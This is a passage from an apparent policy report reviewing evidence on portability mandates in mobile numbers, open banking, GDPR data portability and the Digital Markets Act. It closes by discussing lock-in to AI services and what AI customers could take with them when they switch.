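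Lyons compared 30 countries between 1999 and early 2006 and took the speed of transfer into account. Where regulators had set a target of five days or less, revenue per minute fell by 7.7 to 9.0 percent, and the effect took about a year to appear. In Lyons's preferred model, about 38 percent of any price change in one quarter carries over into the next, so an initial fall of 7.7 percent grows to 12.4 percent in the long run. Other estimates of the long-run fall are as high as 14.5 percent. Where the target was longer, as in Portugal (20 days) or France (30 days), Lyons found no significant effect.

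Lyons chose the five-day threshold to divide the observations about evenly, so the exact figure has no special meaning. The data also record regulators' targets rather than the time transfers actually took. Regulators who set strict targets may have been stricter with carriers in other ways.

All the major American markets adopted mobile number portability at the same time, so studies there have no untreated region for comparison, but they can compare plans or carriers. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that average monthly prices fell by $0.19 (1 percent) for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.64 (5 percent) for medium plans and $10.29 (7 percent) for the largest. An earlier draft reported falls of $0.50, $3.30 and $8.00, and attributed the pattern to carriers charging more to customers with high switching costs. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in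 *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found that list prices fell by 5.4 percent, which saves about $130 over a two-year contract. The general decline in mobile prices may explain some of this fall.

Chile's 2012 reform let customers keep their number and freed them from contract restrictions. Ale's *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* used customers' bills to find that the average price fell by 7.2 percent. Carriers also gave new customers smaller introductory discounts, as Jeon and Menicucci's model of portability predicts. Oré Mónago's *The effect of switching costs on prices* points out that Ale's data came from only one carrier. Chile's regulator announced a much larger fall of 20 to 25 percent, according to RCR Wireless News' *Number portability helps lower telecom prices in Chile*. That figure appears to be the whole change since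 portability began, including any decline that would have happened anyway.

Abolfathi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the largest sample, 563 carriers in 178 countries between 2000 and 2017. Average revenue per user, their measure of price, rose by 16 percent after portability, and each carrier's operating profit rose by about $47 million a quarter.

The proposed explanation is that carriers use cheap prepaid service to recruit customers they hope to move later to more expensive monthly contracts. When leaving is difficult, carriers compete for these customers by selling prepaid service at very low prices. Portability makes it easier for the customers to buy the monthly contract from another carrier, so the discounts shrink. The data fit this explanation, since revenue per prepaid user rose by 16 percent while revenue per contract user barely changed.

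Revenue per user is an imperfect measure of price because it can rise when minutes become cheaper and people talk for longer. Oré Mónago estimated that a reform in Peru that made switching easier led customers who switched to use about 40 percent more minutes. Abolfathi and colleagues' finding on revenue per user is therefore compatible with Lyons's finding on revenue per minute. The rise in profits is harder to explain away, and it means portability does not necessarily cost established carriers money.

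Portability can also raise one price directly. In many countries the prefix used to tell callers which mobile network they were calling, and so what the call would cost. Once customers can take their numbers elsewhere, it no longer does. Buehler and Haucap model two mobile networks that charge for completing calls from landlines. If the price of a call is p, callers make a − bp calls, and each call costs the network c to complete. When callers know which network they are calling, each network charges the monopoly price,

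(a + bc) / 2b.

When callers know only the average charge, a network that raises its own charge loses fewer calls, because callers notice only part of the increase. Both networks then charge

(2a + bc) / 3b.

With a = 10, b = 1 and c = 1, the charge rises from 5.5 to 7 and the number of calls falls from 4.5 to 3. The networks' profit from these calls also falls, from 20.25 to 18.

Regulators can prevent this by capping the charge. Portugal instead plays a tone when a call goes to another network. Finland tried the same but dropped it after complaints. The problem does not arise in the United States, where prefixes never identified the mobile network. This effect is specific to telephones, but a similar one could occur wherever the thing customers take with them also gives information to third parties.

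### Switching

The number of people who use portability varies widely between countries. The Latin American figures in the table come from Oré Mónago and the Philippine figures from Olivo and colleagues. For Latin America, the last column shows transfers divided by the number of mobile lines in 2014.

| Country and period | Numbers transferred | Share of mobile lines |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, first two and a half years | 2.5 million | 9.4% |
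| Colombia, first two years | 1.3 million | 2.4% |
| Peru, 2010 to 2014 | 269,000 | 0.9% |
| Peru, 2015 | 877,000 | 2.9% |
| Philippines, September 2021 to December 2024 | 71,704 | 0.05% |

Peru allowed carriers five business days for a transfer when it introduced portability in 2010, and few people used it. In July 2014 the regulator cut the limit to one day. From January 2015 carriers could sell only handsets that worked on any network, and they had to offer an option without a minimum term. Transfers rose after the first change and much faster after the second. Numbers had been portable for more than four years before these changes, so the obstacles must have been the delay, locked handsets and minimum-term contracts.

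Speed mattered in Britain too. Lyons cites research by the consultancy NERA, which found that a transfer originally took 25 days on average and only 12 percent of households that changed carrier kept their number. When the average fell to five days, the share rose to 18 percent among households and from about half to 80 percent among businesses.

In the Philippines, number transfers are fast and free, but hardly anyone requests one. Carriers met the 48-hour limit for 88 percent of requests. In a survey of 452 subscribers, 80 percent said they were not at all familiar with the portability law, and 31 percent of that group said they would probably have switched if they had known about it. Lack of awareness explains only part of the low demand, since more than half of those surveyed were unlikely to switch, and most of them were satisfied with their carrier.

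Olivo and colleagues argue that transfers are a poor measure of success, because the law may discipline carriers simply by letting people leave. This is a fair point in principle and would explain how prices could fall in a country with little switching. But the law has this effect only if carriers believe customers might leave, and most Philippine subscribers did not know they could keep their number when they switched.

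More switching does not always lower prices either. Lyons reports that in South Korea more customers changed carrier after portability, but prices kept falling at about 7 percent a year, as they had before. The country's competition authority later fined three carriers $78.5 million for coordinating from 2015 to 2022 so that none of them gained or lost too many customers through portability. Transfers fell from 3,000 a day in 2014 to 200 a day in 2016. Recording every transfer may make such an agreement easier to police, because each carrier can see whether the others are keeping to it.

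### Market structure

The results on market share and profit bear most directly on entrenchment, and they are more mixed than the results on price. Lower prices help customers whether or not an incumbent loses ground, and customers can switch in large numbers between the two biggest firms without reducing those firms' combined share.

In Buehler and Haucap's model, the incumbent starts with a larger share because customers face a switching cost to join its rival. Portability removes that cost, and the two firms end up with equal shares and equal prices. The entrant's customers pay more than before, since it no longer has to offer a discount to attract them.

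Wei and Zhu's *Pro-Competition Public Policy in Network Markets with Switching Costs* analysed 218 carriers in 52 countries from 2003 to 2009. After portability, small carriers gained market share relative to large ones, especially in fast-growing and less concentrated markets, but large carriers still made greater profits. Abolfathi and colleagues note in *The Asymmetric Impact of Customer Information Portability on Service Competition* that the journal version, Wei and Zhu (2018), found a similar effect on concentration when it looked only at countries that had to follow the EU mandate. This makes it less likely that the result comes from governments choosing a convenient moment to introduce portability.

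Keller and colleagues suggest an explanation. Just before portability begins, an old dominant carrier has some customers who joined before there was an alternative and are waiting to leave, and many others who will stay at almost any price. Keeping the first group would take a large price cut, which would reduce what the carrier earns from the second. A young rival has few loyal customers, so it loses less by cutting prices and cuts them more. The leader gives up some market share but keeps its margin.

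The evidence for this account is weak. Keller and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and their regression has 199 observations. They ran it in six versions, using three measures of a carrier's size. Larger carriers priced significantly higher than their earlier trend predicted in only one version, and another weakly supported the opposite. Chen and colleagues corrected for the effect of a carrier's quality on both its size and its prices, and found that larger American carriers cut prices more than small ones.

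Their study also found that Verizon, which had the best network, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut prices by almost the same amount, 5.6 and 5.7 percent. Averaged over the cities in the study, Verizon's market share rose by 1.3 percentage points and AT&T's fell by 4.2. Portability therefore helped a large incumbent that offered better service and hurt another whose customers had stayed partly to keep their numbers. Only the advantage AT&T lost fits the definition of entrenchment, since Verizon's gain came from a better product.

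Peru looks like the clearest success against concentration, but customers who kept their numbers when they switched carriers can explain less than half of the change, if the market shares count lines. The two largest carriers held 94 percent of the market at the end of 2014 and just above 87 percent a year later. Peru had about 30 million lines, so they lost the equivalent of about two million. Only 877,000 numbers changed carrier that year, and some of those may have moved between the two leaders. Most of the fall must have come from new lines or from customers who gave up their old numbers. The handset rule may have helped with this, but so did the arrival of a fourth carrier at the end of 2014.

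The established carriers also responded by offering very cheap unlimited calls within their own networks. These discounts make a large network more attractive because a customer is more likely to have friends on it. They can create a new switching cost in place of the one the regulator removed.

In the Philippines, DITO entered a market of two large carriers in 2021, a few months before portability began. It won customers from both for the first ten months, but its net gains then shrank and eventually became losses. By the end of 2024, about 15 percent of all transfers had gone to DITO and 67 percent to Smart, one of the two established carriers.

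The Philippine mandate also imposes a fixed compliance cost. Each of the three carriers paid 40 million pesos to set up the joint company that manages transfers. They also share the cost of a clearing house that can handle 10 million transfers a year, though more than 99 percent of that capacity goes unused. The initial payment was about 0.04 percent of annual mobile revenue for the two large carriers, but it would be 0.4 percent of the minimum capital the law requires of an entrant. DITO considered the payment heavy at first but not later, and Olivo and colleagues conclude that it is not a serious barrier to entry.

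### Conditions for success

A phone number is a simple asset because it means the same on every network and a new carrier needs nothing else from the old one to use it. The old carrier also keeps almost nothing like the derived services that can make portability hurt entrants in Lam and Liu's model. The idea that these features matter is an inference from how the mandate works, since none of the studies compares simple assets with complicated ones. A customer's history with an AI assistant would have these features to a much lesser degree.

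The evidence for fast transfer is more direct. Prices fell only in the countries with quick transfer targets, British customers used portability more when it became faster, and Peruvian transfers rose after the regulator cut the delay. The Philippines shows that speed is not enough if customers are unaware of their right, and Peru shows that it may not be enough if something else, such as the handset, still ties customers to their carrier.

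Portability also works only if there are already rivals worth switching to. The American customers who left AT&T could join a better network in the same city. None of these studies shows that portability brought a new carrier into a market. DITO had to build a network before anyone could switch to it, and the rules for new Philippine carriers required at least 10 billion pesos of capital, 250 times the payment for the transfer system. Similarly, a new AI company has to train a good model before it can win customers from the leading developers.

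## Before-and-after studies of open banking and account switching

Bank data resembles an AI customer's history more than a phone number does, because it is sensitive, changes daily, and has to be interpreted by a new supplier before it is useful. Governments that gave customers the right to share this data also had to decide who could receive it, and in Europe the receiving firm needs a licence. Among industries with portability mandates, banking is therefore the closest example of portability and safety rules arriving together.

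### How open banking works

Open banking lets a bank's customers share their transaction data with other financial firms. For example, a customer might want a budgeting app to show her current account beside her credit card. The app sends her to her bank's secure page, where she proves her identity and consents to sharing her data. The bank then sends her transactions to the app through an application programming interface (API), a standard set of commands that one firm's computers use to request data from another's. Most schemes also let an app start a payment from the account.

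Before open banking, many apps asked customers for their passwords, logged in as them and copied the data off the screen. This practice, called screen scraping, was insecure and unreliable.

In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to build these interfaces. The system opened in January 2018, the same month the European Union's revised Payment Services Directive took effect. Britain created a body to write one technical standard, while the EU left much of the detail to national regulators and industry, and adoption varied. By late 2024 British banks were answering more than 1.6 billion requests a month, according to Ma's *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech*, a study of European finance apps.

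Request counts overstate how much customers use open banking, because apps refresh their data in the background. Tearsheet's *Open banking's paywall era* reported that only about 13 percent of the nearly two billion monthly requests to the American bank JPMorgan came directly from a customer's action.

### Moving the whole account

Open banking leaves a customer's account where it is, while Britain's Current Account Switch Service moves the account and its regular payments to a new bank and redirects payments sent to the old account. It completed 99.3 percent of switches within seven working days, according to the Current Account Switch Service (2026), and 53 banks and building societies take part.

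Customers completed 411,384 switches through the Current Account Switch Service between July and September 2026, 42 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to its operator, Pay.UK (*Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023*, 2026). They had completed 608,528 in the first half of the year, so the nine-month total was about 1.02 million, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

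Even so, few people switch. Retail Banker International counted 1,457,165 switches in 2023, 1,190,676 in 2024 and 1,054,521 in 2025. About 51 million adults held a current account, so the switching rate for 2025 was less than 2.1 percent. The phone studies suggested that portability needs speed and public awareness. The switch service is fast, and 75 percent of consumers know about it. Most account holders evidently have no strong reason to move. The large swings between quarters probably come more from banks' offers to new customers than from changes in how easy it is to switch.

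### Investment in newcomers

Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025), in *Customer data access and fintech entry*, studied whether open banking brings in new firms. They compiled a database of open banking policies in 168 countries, 49 of which had adopted their main policy by October 2021. They measured venture capital investment in fintechs, which provide financial services through new technology.

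Babina and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, as the phone studies did, comparing countries that had adopted a policy with countries in the same region that had not yet done so. They accounted for the level of venture investment in other industries. To avoid gaps in the data, they used data from 2011 to 2021 for 21 countries with established venture markets.

In their April 2024 manuscript, deposited as the article's preprint, Babina and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.31 in the logarithm of the number of fintech deals and 0.87 in the logarithm of the money invested, or about 36 percent more deals and 139 percent more money. The median country had 19 deals worth $89 million in a typical year, so the estimates imply about seven more deals and $125 million more investment. In an early draft dated April 2022, Babina, Buchak and Gornall had estimated a 50 percent rise in investment.

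Venture investment did not rise before countries adopted open banking, and it increased sharply afterwards. It grew in lending, payments and consumer finance but not in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which make little use of bank data. This pattern makes a general boom in financial start-ups a less likely explanation. However, there are few independent cases, because more than half of the 21 countries came under the same European directive and the study weights them as one. Venture investment also measures investors' expectations rather than how many customers the new firms won.

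Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2026) compared Spanish payment fintechs, which the European rules affected most, with other Spanish fintechs between 2014 and 2022. After the rules took effect, the payment firms performed better and became more productive. They also relied less on long-term bank debt and raised more money from shareholders.

### Loans to small firms

The most convincing evidence on borrowers comes from a separate British scheme, which from 2017 required the nine largest banks to share small business customers' account data with other lenders if the customer agreed. The scheme covered only firms with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared firms with sales of £10 million to £25 million to firms with sales of £25 million to £40 million, before and after the scheme began.

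Each year, about 5.3 percent of the firms in the sample borrowed from a lender they had not used in the previous three years. According to a 2025 presentation by Babina and colleagues, the scheme raised this rate by 1.53 percentage points among eligible firms, or 29 percent of the average. The increase came mainly from nonbank lenders, and interest costs fell for eligible firms that borrowed from these new lenders.

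Customers of the nine banks gained, but the scheme had no detectable effect on firms whose lenders did not have to share data, so the gains are unlikely to come from something else that helped all firms below the limit. The scheme made it easier for firms to add or change lenders, but firms that had never borrowed did not benefit. The effect may also differ for the smallest businesses, since firms with sales above £10 million are much larger.

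### Customers who do not share

Open banking can raise prices for people who keep their data private. Suppose ten people want the same loan. Five would cost a lender 3 percent a year and five would cost 7 percent, but only their own bank knows which are which. An outside lender has to base its rate on the average cost, 5 percent. If three of the cheaper borrowers then share their records, outside lenders can offer them a rate near 3 percent. The other seven cost 5.9 percent on average, so outside lenders charge them more.

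Babina and colleagues built a model with this mechanism and fitted it to data on American mortgages and British attitudes to privacy. In the model, about 60 percent of the borrowers who are cheapest to lend to share their data, and hardly any of the others do. Outside lenders charge borrowers who do not share slightly higher rates. But more lenders enter the market, because they are less likely to end up with only the risky borrowers. In the main version of the model, the benefit of extra choice outweighs the higher rates for everyone.

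This result depends on how much people value privacy. If their reluctance to share falls below about 85 percent of the British level, some borrowers end up worse off. The fewer people refuse for privacy reasons, the more lenders treat a refusal as a sign of poor finances. When firms use the data to give better financial advice, people who refuse face no such penalty, and all customers gain.

Evidence on who shares their data is harder to fit to the model. Nam (2022), in *Open banking and customer data sharing*, found that borrowers at a German online lender were more likely to get a loan, and paid lower rates, if they shared bank data. But according to Ma's summary, riskier borrowers were more likely to share. In Britain, Babina and colleagues found that people who had missed bill payments used open banking more. These findings may be compatible with the model, which concerns the risk that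 remains after lenders have checked a credit score. Someone with a poor score and a healthy bank balance has the most to gain from sharing.

### What the licence did to newcomers

Ma describes critics' fear that open banking is a "walled garden", open only to authorised firms and most useful to those with money and connections. Authorised firms must meet requirements on capital, operational risk and customer protection. The European directive required at least €50,000 in capital from firms that start payments and none from firms that only read accounts, though both need insurance. These sums are small, and staff, security systems and regulatory reporting probably cost much more. Neither Ma nor Babina and colleagues estimate those costs, so the burden on newcomers has to be inferred from how they fared.

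Ma tracked the 1,000 most downloaded finance apps each month in Britain and 19 EU countries. Many apps operate in several countries but are licensed in only some. Ma compared each app's results in countries where it had a licence with its results in the same month in countries where it did not. An improvement to the app itself would reach every country and so would not affect the comparison.

| Outcome | Change with a licence |
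|---|---|
| Downloads | +17.4% |
| Revenue | +19.5% |
| Monthly active users | +19.2% |
| Daily active users | +14.2% |
| Revenue per user | +3% |

Companies that had launched their first app after 2016 gained more than older fintechs. Traditional banks' own apps lost ground to fintechs after authorisation.

The estimated gains may partly reflect sales campaigns, since a company that extends its licence to Spain may start one there at the same time. Ma allows for advertising, but not for local staff or partnerships. The gains are also modest for most apps. The median app in the sample had about 100 downloads per country per month, so an increase of 17.4 percent means about 18 more.

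Firms without a licence also gained, which is the strongest evidence that the benefits were not confined to authorised firms. Unlicensed firms can work as the agent of an authorised firm, or use its software and legal status under their own brand. The investment app Freetrade, for example, connected to banks through TrueLayer, an authorised provider. Downloads of such firms' apps rose by about 5 percent within a year of connecting. The effects were smaller than for authorised firms, though Ma notes that the study may understate them because the dates of the connections are uncertain.

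In an agency arrangement, the authorised firm remains legally responsible for compliance and customer protection, so its compliance work can serve many other firms. Downstream reuse would similarly let a company that builds on an AI model rely on the developer's safety record. Such reliance depends on someone accepting responsibility for the result, which an AI developer would not do for a rival merely by publishing its test files. An agency arrangement also makes the smaller firm dependent on its partner, which may become a powerful intermediary.

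Other results give the critics some support. In Britain, the apps that adopted open banking tended to be young, but also to have strong past results, support more languages and run on more than one type of device. This was most true of early adopters. Companies using open banking updated their existing apps more often after the pandemic began, but they did not launch more new ones. Ma suggests that the continuing cost of compliance and maintaining the connections may have left fewer resources for new products.

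Another limitation of Ma's method is that it measures only how a licence affected apps that obtained one, so it misses start-ups that abandoned their applications or never applied. Entry was evidently possible under licensing, but the number of entrants it kept out is unknown.

### Mandated and voluntary schemes

Of the countries that had decided whether to require banks to share data, 88 percent required it, including Britain, Brazil and Australia. Singapore, Malaysia and Russia relied instead on technical standards, shared infrastructure or industry discussions. Only 18 percent of schemes require newcomers to share data in return, and Britain's order covered only the nine largest banks. Such unequal mandates put most of the cost of building the system on incumbents.

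Babina and colleagues found that policies forcing banks to share data account for the rise in investment. Columbia Business School described the same pattern in the early draft as a sign that banks are reluctant to share voluntarily. This comparison between countries is fairly weak. Of the three countries just named with voluntary schemes, only Russia is among the 21 with enough venture data. Countries also choose their policies, and those where people trust fintechs with their data adopted open banking sooner. The British business lending scheme is better evidence for a mandate, because the gains went only to customers of banks that were required to take part.

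Banks have a clear reason not to share customer data, since a customer is easier to keep when no other bank can see their data. In North America, fintechs long depended on intermediaries such as Plaid and Yodlee, which obtained the data through a mix of agreements with individual banks and screen scraping. This worked unevenly. Babina and colleagues cite a budgeting service that reported a median success rate of 44 percent for Yodlee's connections to Canadian banks in 2023. In the United States, Fidelity and the bank PNC stopped supporting Plaid late that year.

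In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule giving customers a right to share their financial data, and banks challenged it in court. In August 2025 the bureau reopened the rule, including the question of whether banks could charge for access, and that October a federal judge barred it from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered. Meanwhile, JPMorgan began negotiating paid agreements with the data intermediaries. An access fee could help cover the cost of the interfaces, but a bank that is the only source of a customer's data can charge more than its costs. The fee then works like a switching cost that a rival has to pay.

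### The largest banks

More investment, downloads and new lenders show that newcomers were active, but not that the largest banks lost their position. The switch service provides figures for individual banks, and Newswav (2026) published those for October to December 2025.

| Provider | Type | Net accounts gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Established building society | +64,527 |
| Barclays | Established bank | +18,534 |
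| Lloyds Bank | Established bank | +12,073 |
| Monzo | Newcomer | +9,074 |
| Starling | Newcomer | −4,299 |
| Chase | Newcomer owned by JPMorgan | −13,886 |
| HSBC | Established bank | −20,818 |
| Santander | Established bank | −23,795 |
| Halifax | Established bank | −25,629 |

The three newcomers together lost about 9,100 accounts. Most accounts moved between established firms, and some of the apparent winners and losers, Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, belong to one group, which lost about 17,000 accounts overall. In the next quarter, January to March 2026, Monzo gained 21,894 accounts, but Nationwide and Lloyds Bank still gained more, according to the Current Account Switch Service.

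These figures understate the newcomers' growth because they leave out anyone who opens an account with Monzo and keeps their old one. A newcomer can build a large business from such customers, though their salaries and savings may stay with the old bank.

Ma's results for banks suggest a larger effect on incumbents. To measure how exposed each bank was to competition, Ma compared its 2018 app description with the 2023 descriptions of authorised fintech apps. After open banking began, banks with above-average similarity lent 12.5 percent less and held 9.3 percent less in deposits than other banks in the same country. The effect appeared among banks above the median size, while smaller banks were largely unaffected.

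This result does not measure market concentration, though it looks like a loss for incumbents. The above-median group includes half of all banks, many of them far from dominant. The comparison is also with other banks, so some of the missing loans may have gone to established competitors. Banks whose apps already resembled fintech apps in 2018 may have differed in other ways that affected their lending, such as having more customers who were comfortable borrowing online.

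The exposed banks adapted by moving money from loans into securities and lending to other banks, and their fees grew relative to their interest income. Their operating income fell by 5.3 percent, but their operating costs fell by 8 percent, and their return on assets rose slightly. Large phone carriers' profits also held up after number portability.

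## Audits, surveys and usage figures on moving data between platforms and between AI services

Britain's open banking order required nine banks to use one technical standard. The European Union's right to move personal data applies to almost every company that holds such data, but it has no common standard. Researchers have tested this right by requesting their own data from companies, and regulators have begun to count how many people use the newer tools that the largest platforms must provide.

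### The right to data portability

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets people ask a company for a copy of their data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". They can then take the file to another company. The first company normally has a month to reply, or three with an extension. People may also ask it to send the data directly to a rival, but few companies have built the connections for this. California, Brazil and China have since created similar rights.

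Lawyers distinguish three kinds of data. In a running app, the name and comments a runner types in are received data, the routes and heart rate the app records are observed data, and the app's guess about which products she might buy is inferred data. Companies must hand over received data, and official guidance asks them to include observed data. They may withhold inferred data.

### Two audits with real requests

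*Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) was the first audit to examine both getting data out of one service and moving it into another. In 2020, three of the researchers sent requests to 182 online services, a mix of the most visited websites in Germany and smaller services where they already had accounts. If they had no account, they opened one and added content for a few days before requesting it.

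Of the 182 services, 135 (74 percent) sent some export on time. Another 23 never replied, and 24 failed in other ways, such as by confirming the request and then sending nothing. Only 52 sent a complete export on time and in a suitable format. Many services used formats such as PDF, which people can read but other companies' software cannot easily process. Twenty companies confused the request with one under the separate right of access, which does not require a reusable format.

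Popular services exported more data than their smaller competitors. Syrmoudis and colleagues had expected the most popular services to export as little as the law allowed, since data helps them keep their customers. They attribute the result to the lack of any system for direct transfers. A large platform loses little by exporting data if the customer has nowhere to take the file.

None of the 190 services checked for imports accepted a file that a rival had produced in response to a GDPR Article 20 request. About 77 percent had no way to import data, and only 13 could import data for all their main functions. Full import was most common among financial services, probably because a separate EU directive requires banks to help customers switch payment accounts.

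In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries*, Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) repeated the exercise to see whether companies had only needed more time. They tracked the exports of 129 services and the import options of 137 from 2020 to 2022.

| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that complied fully | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| Services that sent an export in a suitable format | 41% | 41% | 36% |
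| Successful exports that included observed data | 64% | 64% | 56% |
| Successful exports that included inferred data | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Average wait for an export | 9.7 days | 9.5 days | 8.2 days |
| Services with no import option | 70% | 69% | 68% |

The audit's best-known figure, 16 percent, is the share of services (20 of 129) that complied fully in all three years. In any single year about three in ten complied fully, and 53 percent never did.

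Only three of the 137 services added a way to import data during the period. The abstract reports that popular services offered more import options, but the paper's regression found no significant effect of popularity on import options. Popular services exported significantly more data, and there was weaker evidence that they complied more often.

Syrmoudis and colleagues conclude that smaller companies saw the right to data portability as a bureaucratic burden and missed the chance to win customers with it. But a small company had good reasons not to build an import tool. It would have needed a separate tool for each rival's file format, with little documentation to work from, and customers would have had to wait days for their files. A new phone carrier faced none of these problems, since a phone number needs no conversion.

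Enforcement was also weak. Six years after the right took effect, a public tracker of GDPR fines listed two penalties for breaches of it.

About half of the accounts in the later audit were new and contained mostly invented data, German companies are over-represented, and the data end in 2022. These limits probably do not explain why so few services accepted imports, because the researchers could check for an import option without sending a request.

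The audits also show that a portability mandate can impose a fixed compliance cost. Every service has to receive requests, check identities and produce files, however few customers it has. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest lighter duties for companies with lower turnover, which would let small firms put their effort into importing data. These audits can't establish whether the GDPR as a whole favoured large companies.

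### How many people use it

In a 2019 survey that Syrmoudis and colleagues cite, the share of respondents who said they had used the right to data portability ranged from 6 to 19 percent across EU countries. The share who had moved data to a rival was probably lower. In 2022, 18 percent of the companies in the audit confused the right to data portability with the right of access, and the public may well do the same. Respondents could also have used the right only to download a copy for themselves.

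Company figures also don't measure how many people switch services. According to Google's *California Privacy Rights Report*, millions of American users a year either download their data or delete some of it, but people in either group may continue to use Google.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes portability duties only on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The EU presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. The company must also have run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The seven gatekeepers are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

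Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, six large platform companies have had to let people move their data free of charge and in real time since March 2024. The EU added Booking in May 2024 and gave it six months to comply. Users can also authorise another firm to collect the data for them, which avoids a problem under the GDPR, where people could be left with a downloaded file that no other service would accept. After two years, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reported that "thousands" of people were using the tools and that around 40 firms had connected to them. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the act was fit for purpose, but that start-ups and consumers needed to be made more aware of the opportunities it gave them.

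Google voluntarily offers its data portability tool in Britain, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the company who was using it. Fewer than 20 businesses had applied to use the tool in its first year in the European Economic Area, according to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026). But those businesses served between 200,000 and 250,000 British users by August 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in February, so a few popular apps can produce rapid growth.

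Many more people start a transfer than finish it. One start-up offered people money to share their Google data. Of the 233 who saw the offer, 189 continued, but only 47 completed Google's consent screens. In a second test, 932 people saw the offer, 822 continued and 238 finished. The start-up blamed an orange warning message and the number of boxes to tick. Other firms reported that about 30 percent of users dropped out. Google said that people need to understand what they are sharing, and the CMA agreed that some friction was reasonable.

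These tests also show that portability may have little to do with switching. A person who sells a copy of their search history can go on using Google as before. The CMA's *Data Portability Conduct Requirement* (2026) made the British tool compulsory in June 2026. Its stated aim is to help people use their data with new services or share in its value. Two respondents told the CMA that portability alone would not affect Google's position in search. The requirement also excludes inferred data, although one business argued that competitors needed it. Google therefore keeps this data, and in Lam and Liu's model portability can strengthen an incumbent that does so.

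A start-up told the CMA that if the British rules matched the EU's, it could use the same authorisation steps, storage and compliance controls in both places. A trade association for firms that use Google's tool said it would rather have a mediocre system in many countries than a perfect one in Britain alone.

### Messaging and browsers

The DMA also requires interoperability between messaging services, so that someone can write to WhatsApp users without a WhatsApp account. Only Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger have this duty. The duty covered individual messages first and group chats from September 2025, and it will extend to voice and video calls in September 2027.

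Meta published its technical terms for connecting other services to WhatsApp in March 2024, and the first two connected services, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. The European Commission gave no user numbers for either and considered it too early to judge the effect. Other providers had expressed interest but had not connected. MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026) reports that an outside study for the Commission found no clear demand for interoperable social networks and a risk that interoperability could further entrench strong companies.

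A different DMA duty seems to have changed behaviour faster. Apple and Google must show people a list of alternative browsers and search engines to choose from. The browser company Aloha reported a 250 percent rise in new users, and Firefox's daily users on Apple devices doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and a large percentage rise from a small base can still mean few people. But a faster effect than in messaging is plausible, since the list appears without the user having to look for it.

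### Evidence of lock-in to AI services

By April 2026 the EU had designated 23 services under the DMA, none of them an AI assistant. The numerical test for designation requires three years of large user numbers, which is a long time in this market. The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation.

When the European Commission asked for views on AI, some respondents wanted gatekeepers to make chatbot histories and model parameters transferable. Gatekeepers and their allies replied that competition was already strong. The main concerns, however, were about how competitors reach customers and obtain inputs, including access to operating systems and data, platforms favouring their own AI products, and dependence on the three largest cloud companies.

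In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Parallel proceedings covered how rival AI services work with Google's Android system (European Commission, 2026). The Commission also ordered Meta to restore competing AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. All three measures could help a new assistant find users, but none helps existing customers take anything with them when they leave an assistant.

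There is little direct evidence on how firmly AI customers are tied to their suppliers. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* asserts that business users of large models "all lament high switching costs", but does not say how many users or how high the costs are. Marciniak's review, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), explains why the costs might be high but does not estimate them. A company adapts its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier, and would have to adapt them again to switch.

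Market shares would not show whether customers are locked in either, since a supplier may keep its share because its model is the best. Shares can also shift quickly in a growing market if new customers choose different suppliers, even when no existing customer switches. Better evidence would follow the same customers over time and record whether they replaced their supplier, added a second one or did neither when a rival released a cheaper or more capable model.

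Using several suppliers weakens lock-in because the customer has already done much of the work of connecting to each. A law firm with contracts at two AI companies can send its next project to either, but its older projects may still depend on the first company and would cost money to move. A customer who uses several models may still depend on one supplier. Marciniak points out that models from different developers may run on the same cloud, and that a customer may find it easy to change models but hard to change clouds.

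Fast progress can also discourage customers from switching, even to a much better offer, because their current supplier may soon match it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $200,000 a year on an AI service and a rival offers the same quality for 20 percent less. Switching would save $40,000 a year. If rewriting prompts, testing the results and reconnecting software costs $60,000, the company would need 18 months to break even. If it expects its current supplier to match the price within six months, it would save at most $20,000 by moving, so it should stay. If portability cuts the cost of moving to $15,000, the company would break even in four and a half months.

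### What an AI customer can take along

Conversations, instructions, specialised models and connections to other software differ greatly in how easily they move.

| What the customer has | What can move | What stays behind or needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The text of past conversations | The new assistant has to find what is relevant in a long record |
| Memory or profile | Facts that the customer can see and copy | Inferences that the company does not show |
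| Prompts and instructions | All of the text | Testing and rewording for a different model |
| Fine-tuned model | The customer's training examples | The altered parameters |
| Agent integrations | The customer's own code and descriptions of the work | Access rights, security checks and links specific to one supplier |

The messages users type to an assistant resemble the data that Article 20 already covers, but the assistant's replies and its notes about a user are harder to classify. Syrmoudis and colleagues count a transcript of someone's speech as inferred data because the company's software produced it, and the same reasoning could apply to what an assistant writes. A portability rule for AI would therefore have to mention replies and notes explicitly to include them. Article 20 also covers only personal data, so a business could not use it to move a library of company prompts.

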